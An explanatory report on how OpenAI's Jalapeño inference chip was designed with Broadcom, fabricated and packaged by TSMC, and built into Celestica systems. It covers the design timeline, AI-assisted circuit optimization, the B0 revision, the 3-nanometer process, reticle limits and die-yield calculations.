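# How OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is made: TSMC fabrication, Celestica servers and the path to data centers

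## What Jalapeño is and which company does what

Jalapeño is the first chip from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It is designed to run large language models, the kind of AI that writes text and code. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, and the two unveiled it on June 24, 2026. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the silicon. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer based in Toronto, builds the boards, racks and server systems that hold it. OpenAI plans to start using the first of these systems by the end of 2026.

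### Inference, accelerators and foundries

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn a user's prompt into a reply. Developers set the weights during training, which is slow and expensive. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and OpenAI designed Jalapeño only for inference, as RTHK's *OpenAI unveils AI chip Jalapeno* (2026) explained. A developer pays to train a model once, but each prompt adds to the inference bill, so inference costs grow with the number of users.

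OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes two phases of inference that strain hardware in different ways. In the first, prefill, the system processes the prompt, and the limit is mostly how much arithmetic the chip can do. In the second, decode, it produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token requires reading weights from memory again, so the limit is mostly how fast data can travel between memory and processor. A big model also has to be spread over many chips, and some of them sit idle while they wait for results from the others.

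An accelerator is a chip built to do this arithmetic faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). OpenAI had relied on them almost exclusively for both training and inference, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. Nvidia's flagship Rubin chips handle both jobs, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*. OpenAI told Axios that it was considering its own chips for training too.

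Jalapeño is also a custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), meaning one made for a particular purpose or customer rather than for sale on the open market. Other examples are Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. Jalapeño can run models from developers other than OpenAI. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that they saw it do so in OpenAI's lab, where it also ran the video game Doom as a joke. The chips and servers are nonetheless for OpenAI's use alone, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In September 2026, OpenAI did not rule out a broader rollout but expected to have its "hands full" for a long time, as Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*.

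Most companies that design chips own no factory. Because of the cost, they hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. One scanner costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name*, and the memory maker SK Hynix alone hoped to buy $8 billion worth of chipmaking equipment from the scanners' maker, ASML. A foundry can spread such sums over the chips of many customers, while a company with a single chip design would have to cover them alone and wait years for its factory to be built.

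OpenAI considered having about a dozen factories built and run by established foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD*. By October 2024 it had dropped the idea because of the expense and the long timeline, and focused on chip design instead, according to Reuters' reporting cited by Fortune (2024).

OpenAI still needed to turn its design into something a foundry could make. For this step, Meta, Amazon and Google hire firms such as Broadcom and Marvell, which sell design services and ready-made circuit blocks that are hard to reproduce in-house. OpenAI chose Broadcom, which had already helped Google develop the TPU.

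### The October 2025 agreement

The partnership was at least a year old when the companies announced it. In October 2024, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had a chip team of about 20 people and had secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC through Broadcom for a first chip in 2026, though they said the date could change. The team's leaders included Thomas Norrie and Richard Ho, who had both worked on Google's TPUs (The Star, *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition*, 2024).

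On October 13, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. OpenAI would design the accelerators and systems, and the two companies would develop and deploy them together in OpenAI's facilities and partners' data centers. Broadcom's rack deployment was "targeted to start in the second half of 2026" and to finish by the end of 2029. These targets are for installed racks, which come several manufacturing steps after finished chips.

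OpenAI described the agreements to develop and supply the accelerators as "long-standing", but the companies had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet records the main points of a deal, usually before a full contract. The companies disclosed no financial details, and RTÉ observed that it was not immediately clear how OpenAI would fund the purchase.

Companies state the size of such deals in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because each data center has a fixed supply of power. *OpenAI & Broadcom Partner To Develop 10 Gigawatts Of Custom AI Accelerators* (Mukesh, 2025) compares 10 gigawatts to the needs of more than 8 million American households, or five times the output of the Hoover Dam. Shan and colleagues later reported that a Jalapeño system fills two adjoining racks, holds 128 of the chips and draws about 160 kilowatts, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including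 the equipment around it. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million chips. The true number will differ because cooling takes some of the electricity and later generations of the chip will make up part of the total.

In the weeks before this agreement, OpenAI had also announced a 6-gigawatt supply deal with the chipmaker AMD and a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Broadcom's share of the total was 10 gigawatts out of at least 26.

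### The June 2026 launch

Eight months later, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, and the head of its semiconductor business, Charlie Kawwas, delivered the chip to OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called Jalapeño the first product of a "multi-generation compute platform" and said it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, the release of a finished design to the factory. Broadcom (2026) published nearly the same text.

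In June, Jalapeño existed as engineering samples, early working chips for testing. They were running AI workloads in the lab, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark model, at the clock speed and power planned for production. At launch, OpenAI did not yet give performance figures but promised performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". Tan made a more modest claim, telling Reuters that the chip was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs.

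Performance per watt matters greatly to OpenAI because its data centers are limited by electricity, not budget or floor space, according to Shan and colleagues. With a fixed amount of power, a chip that does 50% more work per watt lets the same site serve 50% more users. OpenAI also wanted to lower its costs and depend less on Nvidia.

On August 25, 2026, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt at peak throughput than Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems, with 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency (the wait for a complete response), on three openly available models. OpenAI supplied all the figures. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in the lab but did not run their full suite of tests. They thought the comparison with Blackwell was incomplete because Nvidia was already starting to ship its successor, Rubin. However, they also put Jalapeño ahead of the best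 published Rubin results on output per megawatt.

OpenAI said in August that, even with Jalapeño, it would continue to widely deploy accelerators from Nvidia and other partners for training and inference.

### The division of labor

| Company | Work on Jalapeño | Who has described the role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Architecture of the chip and system; software | OpenAI |
| Broadcom | Silicon implementation (turning the architecture into a design a foundry can make); networking chips | OpenAI and Broadcom |
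| TSMC | Fabrication of the silicon | Reuters, in The Standard; Shan and colleagues |
| Samsung (probable) | High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor | Shan and colleagues, as "likely" |
| Celestica | Boards, racks and systems | OpenAI and Broadcom |
| Microsoft and other data center partners | Sites for the racks | Broadcom's chief executive; Shan and colleagues, for smaller cloud companies |

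OpenAI's part begins with the architecture, the plan of what the chip contains and how data moves through it. In a GPU, a request for data passes through a complicated shared memory system, and the delay is tolerable only if the chip has plenty of other work to do. OpenAI's engineers instead divided both the processor cores and the memory into slices, so that each group of cores has a slice of memory nearby. A separate network combines results from the slices. Shan and colleagues think this suits small jobs with short deadlines especially well, such as answering a single waiting user. The drawbacks are that programmers must place the weights carefully, and that the chip depends on fetching data before a core needs it, which is harder to predict.

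So the software matters more than it might on another chip. OpenAI's programmers write kernels for the chip, which are programs that each carry out one operation of a model, and some run to about 3,000 lines. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does a growing share of that work. OpenAI says Codex helped the team get three open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) running at high performance within two months, though none of them were in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts. Shan and colleagues regard the software as proven and expect the remaining hurdles to be mostly in hardware, in how many chips the partners can produce and how well they can deploy them.

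Much less is public about some of those partners than about others. In its June announcement, OpenAI credited Broadcom and Celestica. It mentioned Microsoft once, in a quotation from Tan about "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners", and did not mention TSMC or any memory maker. Broadcom's release also omits TSMC and memory makers, although its standard warning to investors lists dependence on contract manufacturing and on a limited number of suppliers as risks.

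Press reports identified TSMC as the chip's manufacturer. According to the Reuters launch report in The Standard, OpenAI's engineers finished the design and sent it to TSMC for manufacturing. Nusca also named TSMC the next day. After OpenAI's engineers presented the chip in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference, *OpenAI Jalapeño*, by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, identified the process as one of TSMC's 3-nanometer technologies. Shan and colleagues identified the specific version as N3P. The 2024 report of reserved capacity also supports TSMC's role, which is about as certain as it could be without being stated in OpenAI's announcement.

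The memory supplier is less certain. Tan told Reuters that SK Hynix and Samsung both supply Broadcom with memory chips, but that doesn't establish whose memory sits beside this processor. Shan and colleagues wrote that it was likely Samsung's. In August, the market research firm TrendForce cited press reports that also pointed to Samsung. In September, it still used the word "reportedly" for Samsung's role while stating TSMC's as fact. Samsung and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent on AI infrastructure in October 2025, which makes Samsung a plausible supplier, but neither company has confirmed in any of these accounts that Samsung makes Jalapeño's memory.

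Broadcom told reporters at the launch to expect the first chips in commercial use at Microsoft and other partners, according to Axios. In August, OpenAI more vaguely placed them "within OpenAI's compute infrastructure", which could mean data center space it rents or owns. Shan and colleagues found that OpenAI was working with neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware, and collecting reliability data with its data center partners.

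## From OpenAI's design to a manufacturable chip: Broadcom's part

To make a chip, TSMC needs a file that fixes the position of every transistor and wire on the die, not just an architecture. Producing that file takes most of a chip company's design effort. OpenAI and Broadcom shared this work for Jalapeño. OpenAI says it took nine months, but press reports differ on what that figure covers.

### From architecture to tape-out

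*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into 13 stages, from planning to volume production. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software that chip engineers use.) In the planning and architecture stages, engineers set targets for performance, power and area, divide the chip into blocks, and give each block a share of the silicon. They also simulate many variants, such as designs with wider or narrower arithmetic units, to see which changes help most.

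OpenAI designed the chip's architecture. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware program, said in June that the team had optimized the design around "the kernels, memory movement, networking, and serving patterns" of frontier models. The chip has one large compute die, whereas AMD and Nvidia increasingly combine several dies in their training processors. The single die may be meant to minimize delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

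Next, engineers write code that describes what the chip does. This code is called RTL, for register-transfer level, because it specifies how data moves between registers (tiny memories inside the chip) and what happens to it on the way. Most teams write it in SystemVerilog. OpenAI used another hardware language, XLS, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), live notes from the company's conference talk.

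The code has to describe logic that can keep up with the chip's clock. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reported that the first chips in OpenAI's lab ran at 1.70 gigahertz, which makes each tick about 0.59 nanoseconds long. Within that time, a signal has to leave one register, pass through the logic and settle at the next register. The slowest such route, called the critical path, limits the speed of everything that shares the clock. Engineers can allow a faster clock by splitting the work on that path over two ticks, but then the result arrives later and the chip needs extra registers to hold the intermediate values.

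Verification, the search for mistakes in the code, can take up to 70% of a project's effort, according to Wong and colleagues. Engineers simulate the chip on millions of random inputs and compare the outputs with a reference model's. For some parts they also use formal verification, in which software tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. If the proof fails, the software produces an example of the fault.

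At some point the team freezes the RTL, and after that it allows only bug fixes. OpenAI's engineers started without a complete specification. They repeatedly simulated AI workloads, changed the code and measured the resulting circuits, and they were still making major changes on the day of the freeze, according to ServeTheHome.

In physical design, software converts the RTL into logic gates, and engineers then decide where the gates go and how to wire them together. This often exposes problems in earlier work. For example, if two blocks are too far apart, a signal may arrive too late, and engineers have to move the blocks or rewrite the RTL. The team then checks that every signal arrives on time, that the chip stays within its power budget, and that the layout obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules. Finally, it sends the finished file to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

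The foundry uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates from which lithography machines print each layer of the chip. A set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. Fabrication then takes three to four months. When the first chips come back, engineers mount them on test boards and look for faults that the simulations missed. A fault in the silicon itself can require a corrected layout, new masks and another round of fabrication.

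Programmers can start work before the chips arrive, using simulators and other stand-ins. OpenAI's simulator, "chilisim", predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5% of measurements on real hardware, according to Shan and colleagues.

### What Broadcom contributed

OpenAI and Broadcom describe Broadcom's main task as "silicon implementation", which normally covers physical design and the final checks, up to tape-out. Axios wrote in June that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom brought specific knowledge. The companies have not published a list of who did what, and their work probably overlapped, because OpenAI's design loop included results from physical design. Changing the code on the day of the freeze would have been risky without quick feedback from the people doing the layout.

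Broadcom also owns circuits that are hard to get elsewhere, especially its high-speed links. Inside a chip, data can travel along thousands of parallel wires, but there is room for far fewer connections to the outside. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) therefore combines data from many wires into a narrow, very fast stream, and another SerDes at the far end separates it again. The signal weakens and blurs as it crosses the copper between them, so the receiving circuit has to reconstruct it billions of times per second.

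Jalapeño has 32 of these lanes, on a small die separate from the compute die. Each carries 200 gigabits per second, for a total of 800 gigabytes per second in each direction. Shan and colleagues report that 24 lanes connect the chip to others in its rack and eight connect it to a larger group of racks. They do not say who designed the circuits. Broadcom probably did, since it implemented the chip and makes the network switches at the other end of the links.

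According to Wong and colleagues, customers can use Broadcom's high-speed links if Broadcom handles the rest of their chip design. A team that wanted to do its own physical design would have to find or develop other links. This helps explain why OpenAI, which has experienced chip architects, would still hire Broadcom for the implementation.

Ready-made circuits also save time. In most modern chips of this complexity, only 20% to 30% of the RTL is custom, and the rest is blocks that the company has used before or licensed. Jalapeño's proportion is not public, but the chip connects to its host processor through PCIe, a standard interface. Companies such as Synopsys sell tested PCIe designs, so OpenAI would have had little reason to create its own.

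Broadcom's third contribution was access to TSMC, where it had reportedly helped OpenAI secure capacity by October 2024. Jalapeño was then at most an architectural concept, and its engineers would not write the first RTL for several more months. Foundries and memory makers have so many orders that chip companies now need to tell them early what they will want. Broadcom, which already buys manufacturing for many chips, is in a stronger position to do this than a newcomer with one unfinished design.

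The June 2026 handover also fits this arrangement, since it suggests that finished silicon goes from TSMC to Broadcom and then to OpenAI. Reuters' account of OpenAI's engineers sending the design to TSMC may be shorthand for a tape-out that Broadcom managed, but there is little public evidence of Broadcom's exact role at this step.

### What the nine months measure

OpenAI counted its nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out" and believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for a high-performance custom chip. In a summary at the top of its June announcement, OpenAI instead wrote "from design to production". That is wrong if production has its usual meaning, because in late August OpenAI was still doing production qualification, the testing that comes before mass production.

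"Initial design" is also vague. At Hot Chips, OpenAI's speakers counted from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, which would put the first RTL around February 2025. Their count of about 16 months ends at the same tape-out but begins in mid-2024, when OpenAI started hiring the team. Both figures can be right, because the seven months before the first RTL went to recruiting and working out the architecture, which OpenAI's timeline places in late 2024.

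Some reports extend the nine months to include fabrication. Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency*, counts nine months from RTL to first silicon. The summary of *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip"), an article by the Chinese engineer zartbot, says OpenAI had a physical chip after nine months. Neither account fits a November 2025 tape-out, because fabrication takes three to four months and the first chips could hardly have existed before February 2026, a year after the first RTL.

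They may have reached the lab later. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had done only three months of work on actual silicon, which suggests May. But OpenAI's timeline shows its Codex model running in "early 2026", so the date is uncertain by a few months.

| From | To | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months | Shan and colleagues |
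| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out | About a year | OpenAI's timeline, in ServeTheHome |
| First RTL, about February 2025 | Tape-out | About 9 months | OpenAI's talk, in ServeTheHome |
| First RTL | First silicon, between February and May 2026 | 12 to 15 months | Calculated from the dates above |
| Tape-out | Benchmark results, August 2026 | About 9 months | Shan and colleagues |

The last row is easy to misread because of a coincidence. Shan and colleagues describe the August results as coming "just 9 months into the program", but they mean nine months after tape-out.

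According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for an advanced accelerator. Because that range starts at the concept, the comparable figure for Jalapeño is about a year, or 16 months if hiring is included, rather than nine months. OpenAI was still quicker than usual, especially for a new team.

### How OpenAI used its own models

OpenAI attributed the speed to close collaboration between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of its own AI models. It did not say how much time each saved.

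OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the method on the company's podcast. Engineers gave a model "components that humans have already optimized" and used a lot of computing power to search for further improvements. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman said human designers would have needed weeks to find some of them. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post about the same remarks, warns against concluding from them that AI can now design chips. In Brockman's account, the model searched for improvements within a problem that people had set up.

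This kind of search suits arithmetic circuits because there are many ways to build a multiplier, and software can check that a new version gives the same answers as the old one, then measure its size and speed. The change of hardware language, which zartbot calls a precondition for bringing in AI, may also have helped.

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published more detail about how its models helped design the chip in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The team had been using GPT-4o on Jalapeño since early 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). In the vector units, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers, the models changed the adders, the multipliers and the circuits that convert between number formats. In the matrix units, which do most of a language model's arithmetic, they redesigned the circuits that multiply pairs of low-precision numbers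 and add up the results.

One new multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but still needed two cycles. OpenAI estimates that all the changes together made the vector units about 13% smaller and the matrix units about 10% smaller, and says that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

In August, Shan and colleagues had reported 8% for the vector units and the same 10% for the matrix units. The November figures may differ because they count only standard cells, the small predesigned circuits that software assembles into logic. If standard cells fill about 60% of a vector unit, a 13% saving on them is an 8% saving on the whole unit. The matrix units would then have to consist almost entirely of standard cells, which is plausible for a block that does little except arithmetic. Alternatively,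 OpenAI may have revised its estimate.

ServeTheHome noted a third number from the August talk, a 56% gain over a human baseline for a multiplier that works on 16-bit numbers, but did not make clear whether the gain was in area, power, speed or some combination.

Jalapeño's compute die is already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so the space saved was valuable. Shrinking the matrix units by 10% makes room for about 11% more of them in the same area. OpenAI says the optimized circuits let it increase computing performance without delaying the chip. The saving across the whole die was less than 10%, because the die also holds memory, control logic and the on-chip network.

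These percentages also depend on how good the original circuits were. OpenAI compared the models' work with its own engineers' first versions, and a young team in a hurry may have left a lot to improve. The results from AMD are more convincing because experienced engineers had already heavily optimized the original circuits. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. 凤凰网 reported that AMD included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI says the work took under five months and would normally have taken about a year.

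So the models improved Jalapeño's circuits, but it is less clear that they explain most of the short schedule. Savings of weeks do not account for the difference between a normal project's schedule and this one. Shan and colleagues believe that AI sped up the design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Hart writes that AI models wrote more than half of the chip's core, but OpenAI's August article gives no such proportion.

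### Why OpenAI revised the chip

Engineers call each version of a chip's silicon a stepping and label it with a letter and a number, starting with A0. By convention, a new number means a small fix, often only to the wiring, while a new letter means the designers also changed the transistors underneath. A new stepping is still the same product, so Jalapeño's B0 is not the second-generation chip that OpenAI is developing separately.

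A0 chips rarely go into production, according to Wong and colleagues. Jalapeño's A0 seems to have been a good one. It ran OpenAI's models in June and produced all the benchmark results that OpenAI presented in August. OpenAI rates the chip at 700 watts but measured no more than 550 watts of sustained power in those tests.

One known weakness of A0 was its limited tracing, the ability to record what each part of the chip is doing from moment to moment. Programmers need these records to find out why a program is slow. Shan and colleagues say that tracing is much better on B0, probably because of what the engineers learned from A0.

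B0 was in the factory by August 25, 2026. If A0 reached the lab in May, the engineers had about three months to test it, change the design and tape out again. They may well have started on B0 before they had a working A0.

B0's main benefit is roughly 25% better performance per watt. The B0 chips were still being made when Shan and colleagues reported this figure, so it presumably came from simulations. OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that they planned to raise the clock from 1.70 to 1.80 gigahertz. That is only a 6% increase, and faster clocks tend to use more power per operation, so most of the gain must come from other changes.

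A revision like this takes time because OpenAI and Broadcom have to pay for new masks, wait for the wafers, and test the chips before they can safely order large numbers of them. Wafers that entered the factory by late August should come out by late December at the latest. Packaging and testing follow, and a production order placed after those tests would need another three to four months of fabrication. On that schedule, B0 chips would not arrive in quantity until well into 2027.

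OpenAI could shorten the wait by ordering production wafers before the tests are finished, but it might have to scrap the wafers if B0 had a serious fault. It could also put A0 chips into the first racks and switch to B0 later. In August, OpenAI did not say which version it would deploy by the end of the year.

Wong and colleagues write that even a three-month delay in this market can cost billions of dollars. But every A0 chip OpenAI installed would take up scarce power that a B0 chip could use better for years. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the chips coming at the end of that year.

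## How TSMC fabricates and packages the chip

A finished Jalapeño is a package that holds a large compute die, a smaller die for communication with other chips, and several stacks of memory. According to Shan and colleagues, the November 2025 tape-out covered the whole package, so by then the engineers had decided where each part would sit and how wires would connect them.

### What the package contains

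ServeTheHome reported the main specifications from a slide OpenAI showed at Hot Chips. Shan and colleagues reported the manufacturing processes, and TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* gave the number of memory stacks.

| Part or property | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | One, close to the largest size a scanner can print, on TSMC's N3P process | Shan and colleagues |
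| Input/output (I/O) die | One, on TSMC's N3E process | Shan and colleagues |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4, at 15.4 terabytes per second | OpenAI's slide, in ServeTheHome |
| Memory stacks | Six | TechRadar |
| Peak arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops in the MXFP4 format | OpenAI's slide, in ServeTheHome |
| Rated power | 700 watts for the whole package | OpenAI |
| Packaging method | TSMC's CoWoS | Shan and colleagues |

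A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. MXFP4 is a number format that stores each value in four bits and uses one scale factor for each group of values.

Each compute die in Nvidia's Rubin is about the same size as Jalapeño's and is made with the same TSMC process. Jalapeño's transistors are therefore no better than Rubin's, and any lead in efficiency has to come from the chip's design, its memory or its software. Shan and colleagues put one Rubin die at 17.5 petaflops in Nvidia's own four-bit format, at 900 to 1,150 watts. That is about 15 to 19 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) per watt, compared with 19 for Jalapeño.

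### Two versions of the 3-nanometer process

The "3 nanometers" in the name of TSMC's process refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, not the size of anything on the chip. Even the most tightly packed wires are more than 20 nanometers apart, center to center.

N3E went into volume production in late 2023 and was the first 3-nanometer version that many chip companies adopted. N3P followed about a year later. It is a slight shrink of N3E, meaning TSMC prints almost the same shapes a little smaller. TSMC aimed for N3P to run 5% faster than N3E at the same power, or use 5% to 10% less power at the same speed, and to fit about 4% more circuitry in the same area.

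Those gains are small, but they matter because the compute die cannot be made larger. OpenAI gives a power figure only for the whole package, but if the compute die draws a round 500 watts, a saving of 5% to 10% is 25 to 50 watts per chip, or about 3 to 6 kilowatts in a rack of 128 chips.

None of the companies has explained why the I/O die uses N3E instead. One likely reason is that its circuits would gain little from smaller transistors. Its high-speed links are partly analog circuits that drive and sense voltages on copper wires outside the package, and their size depends more on that job than on how small TSMC can make a transistor.

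AMD divides its processors in a similar way. Its MI350 has eight compute dies on N3P and two I/O dies on N6, an older process that TweakTown's *AMD details Instinct MI350* calls mature and good for yields and price. In AMD's next generation, N3P is the older process. ServeTheHome reports that AMD uses it for the dies that hold the on-chip network, a shared cache and the memory controllers, because these dies affect performance less than the compute dies do.

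Price is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's choice than for AMD's. N6 is two generations behind N3P, but N3E is nearly the same process, so the saving per wafer is probably small. Saving time is a more plausible reason, because OpenAI was in a hurry and Broadcom had spent about a year longer testing its links on N3E. If Broadcom already had a working design on that process, the team could use it without waiting for a new version. Broadcom has not said whether it reused an existing design.

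Putting the links on their own die also leaves more of the compute die for computing, whichever process TSMC uses for the link die. It lets the engineers revise the compute die, as they did for B0, without necessarily changing the links.

### From blank wafer to tested die

TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across and less than a millimeter thick. It first builds the transistors in the surface of the silicon, then adds more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above them.

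Most layers go through the same cycle. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A scanner then projects the pattern of one mask onto the resist. Developer fluid washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil of the pattern. Other machines etch the exposed material, or implant atoms in it to change how it conducts. For a wiring layer, they also fill the etched trenches with metal and polish the surface flat. The wafer is then ready for the next mask, whose pattern has to line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometers.

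The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. TSMC prints the coarser ones with older, much cheaper scanners that use 193-nanometer light.

A 3-nanometer chip needs around 80 masks. By an industry rule of thumb, a factory takes one to one and a half days per mask, so fabrication takes 80 to 120 days. This agrees with the three to four months that Wong and colleagues give. OpenAI could hardly shorten the wait by paying more, because most of it comes from the number of steps and the queues between machines. A factory can move a few urgent wafers ahead in those queues, but not a whole production run.

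At the end, the wafer holds dozens of complete but uncut dies. Axios' photograph of the June handover shows such a wafer.

The first electrical test happens before the wafer is cut. A machine lowers a card of fine needles onto the contacts of a die, powers it up and sends in test patterns. For this test, chip designers normally add circuits that link the registers in long chains. The tester can then load known values into a chain, let the clock tick once, read out the result and compare it with the correct answer. A mismatch shows roughly where the fault is. The chip's internal memory blocks usually contain their own small test circuits.

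The tester sorts the dies into those that work, those with a fault in a part the chip can do without, and those that are scrap. It can't catch every fault, because the needles have trouble supplying the current a chip draws at full load and the external memory isn't attached yet.

After the test, a saw or laser cuts the wafer along narrow strips between the dies. TSMC makes the I/O dies on separate wafers because N3E needs its own masks and production steps. Those wafers go through the same sequence of tests and cutting.

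### Why the compute die cannot be larger

A scanner exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, moving the wafer between exposures. Each rectangle can measure at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters (Chip Scale Review, 2022). Engineers call this maximum the reticle limit, after another word for a mask. The limit follows from the optics and the size of the mask. The scanner shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its width and height, so the largest rectangle already takes up 104 by 132 millimeters of a mask about 152 millimeters square.

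OpenAI and Broadcom have not published the area of either die. Tom's Hardware estimated from a photograph that the compute die measures 25.46 by 33 millimeters, about 840 square millimeters or 98% of the limit. The true area is probably a little smaller, because a 33-millimeter length would leave no room in the exposure field for the strips where TSMC cuts the wafer.

The main drawback of such a large die is that more dies have defects. However, Jalapeño's compute die wastes very little scanner time because it nearly fills the exposure field. An exposure that prints only two-thirds of the field takes almost as much machine time as a full one, so dies that fit the field badly waste time on some of the most expensive equipment in the factory. SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* includes this effect in its cost model and concludes that smaller dies are not always better.

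OpenAI may not be able to keep this layout in later chips. ASML's newest scanners, called High-NA, print finer patterns but halve the maximum field, according to TechInsights' *The Nvidia versus AMD AI Chiplet Battle*. The industry is working on a mask twice as long to restore the field, but it won't be ready until 2030. TSMC's 3-nanometer process uses the older type of scanner, so the smaller field does not affect Jalapeño. If a later OpenAI chip needed High-NA for some layers, its designers would have to divide the compute die or join two exposures very precisely.

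### How many dies on a wafer work

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a die of the full 858 square millimeters, the terms are 82.4 and 22.8, which leaves about 60 dies. With the 840 square millimeters estimated from photographs, the result is 61.

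Some of these dies will have defects, such as a speck of dust that breaks a wire or joins two together. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

TSMC has not published the defect density of its N3P wafers. At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a die of 8.58 square centimeters would have 0.858 defects on average. The probability that a die has no defects would then be e^(−0.858), or about 42%, so about 25 of the 60 dies would be flawless.

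The result depends heavily on the assumed defect density. At 0.05 defects per square centimeter, 65% of the dies would be flawless, or 39 per wafer. At 0.2, 18% would be flawless, or 11 per wafer. Defect density affects the yield of small dies much less. Dies of 100 square millimeters would have a yield of 90% at 0.1 defects per square centimeter and 82% at 0.2.

A calculation of flawless dies is too pessimistic for a chip like Jalapeño, though, because most of the bad dies have only one or two defects. The same model gives this distribution:

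| Defects on the die | Share of dies | Dies per wafer, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 25 |
| One | 36% | 22 |
| Two | 16% | 9 |
| Three or more | 6% | 3 |

Many of these defects are harmless if the chip can work without the damaged part. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI built in "yield harvesting" for cores and channels. Much of the compute die consists of copies of the same circuit, so the factory can switch off a faulty copy and keep the others. It usually does this by burning tiny fuses on the die, which the chip reads each time it starts to determine which parts to leave off.

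Suppose that 70% of the die consists of such copies and that a defect anywhere in the other 30% is fatal. (OpenAI has not published the real proportions.) The chance that the critical 30% has no defects is e^(−0.257), or 77%, so harvesting can yield at most 46 usable dies per wafer. If OpenAI accepts dies with at most one defect in the repeated part, 41 are usable, and if it accepts two, 45 are. Accepting one defect therefore adds about 15 usable dies per wafer, accepting a second adds about five more, and accepting a third would add only about one.

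Using dies with flaws lowers the cost of each usable die. TSMC's price for OpenAI's wafers is not public, but at an illustrative $20,000 per wafer, each die would cost about $800 if only the 25 flawless ones were usable and about $440 if 45 were.

Dividing the die in two would also have improved the yield. A wafer holds about 133 dies of half the size, and at 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 65% of them would be flawless. That would make 43 pairs, about as many chips as a wafer of full-size dies yields with harvesting. But each pair would need extra circuits to pass data between its halves, which would take up area, use power and add delay. A single die with spare parts is therefore a reasonable choice for a chip meant to avoid delays.

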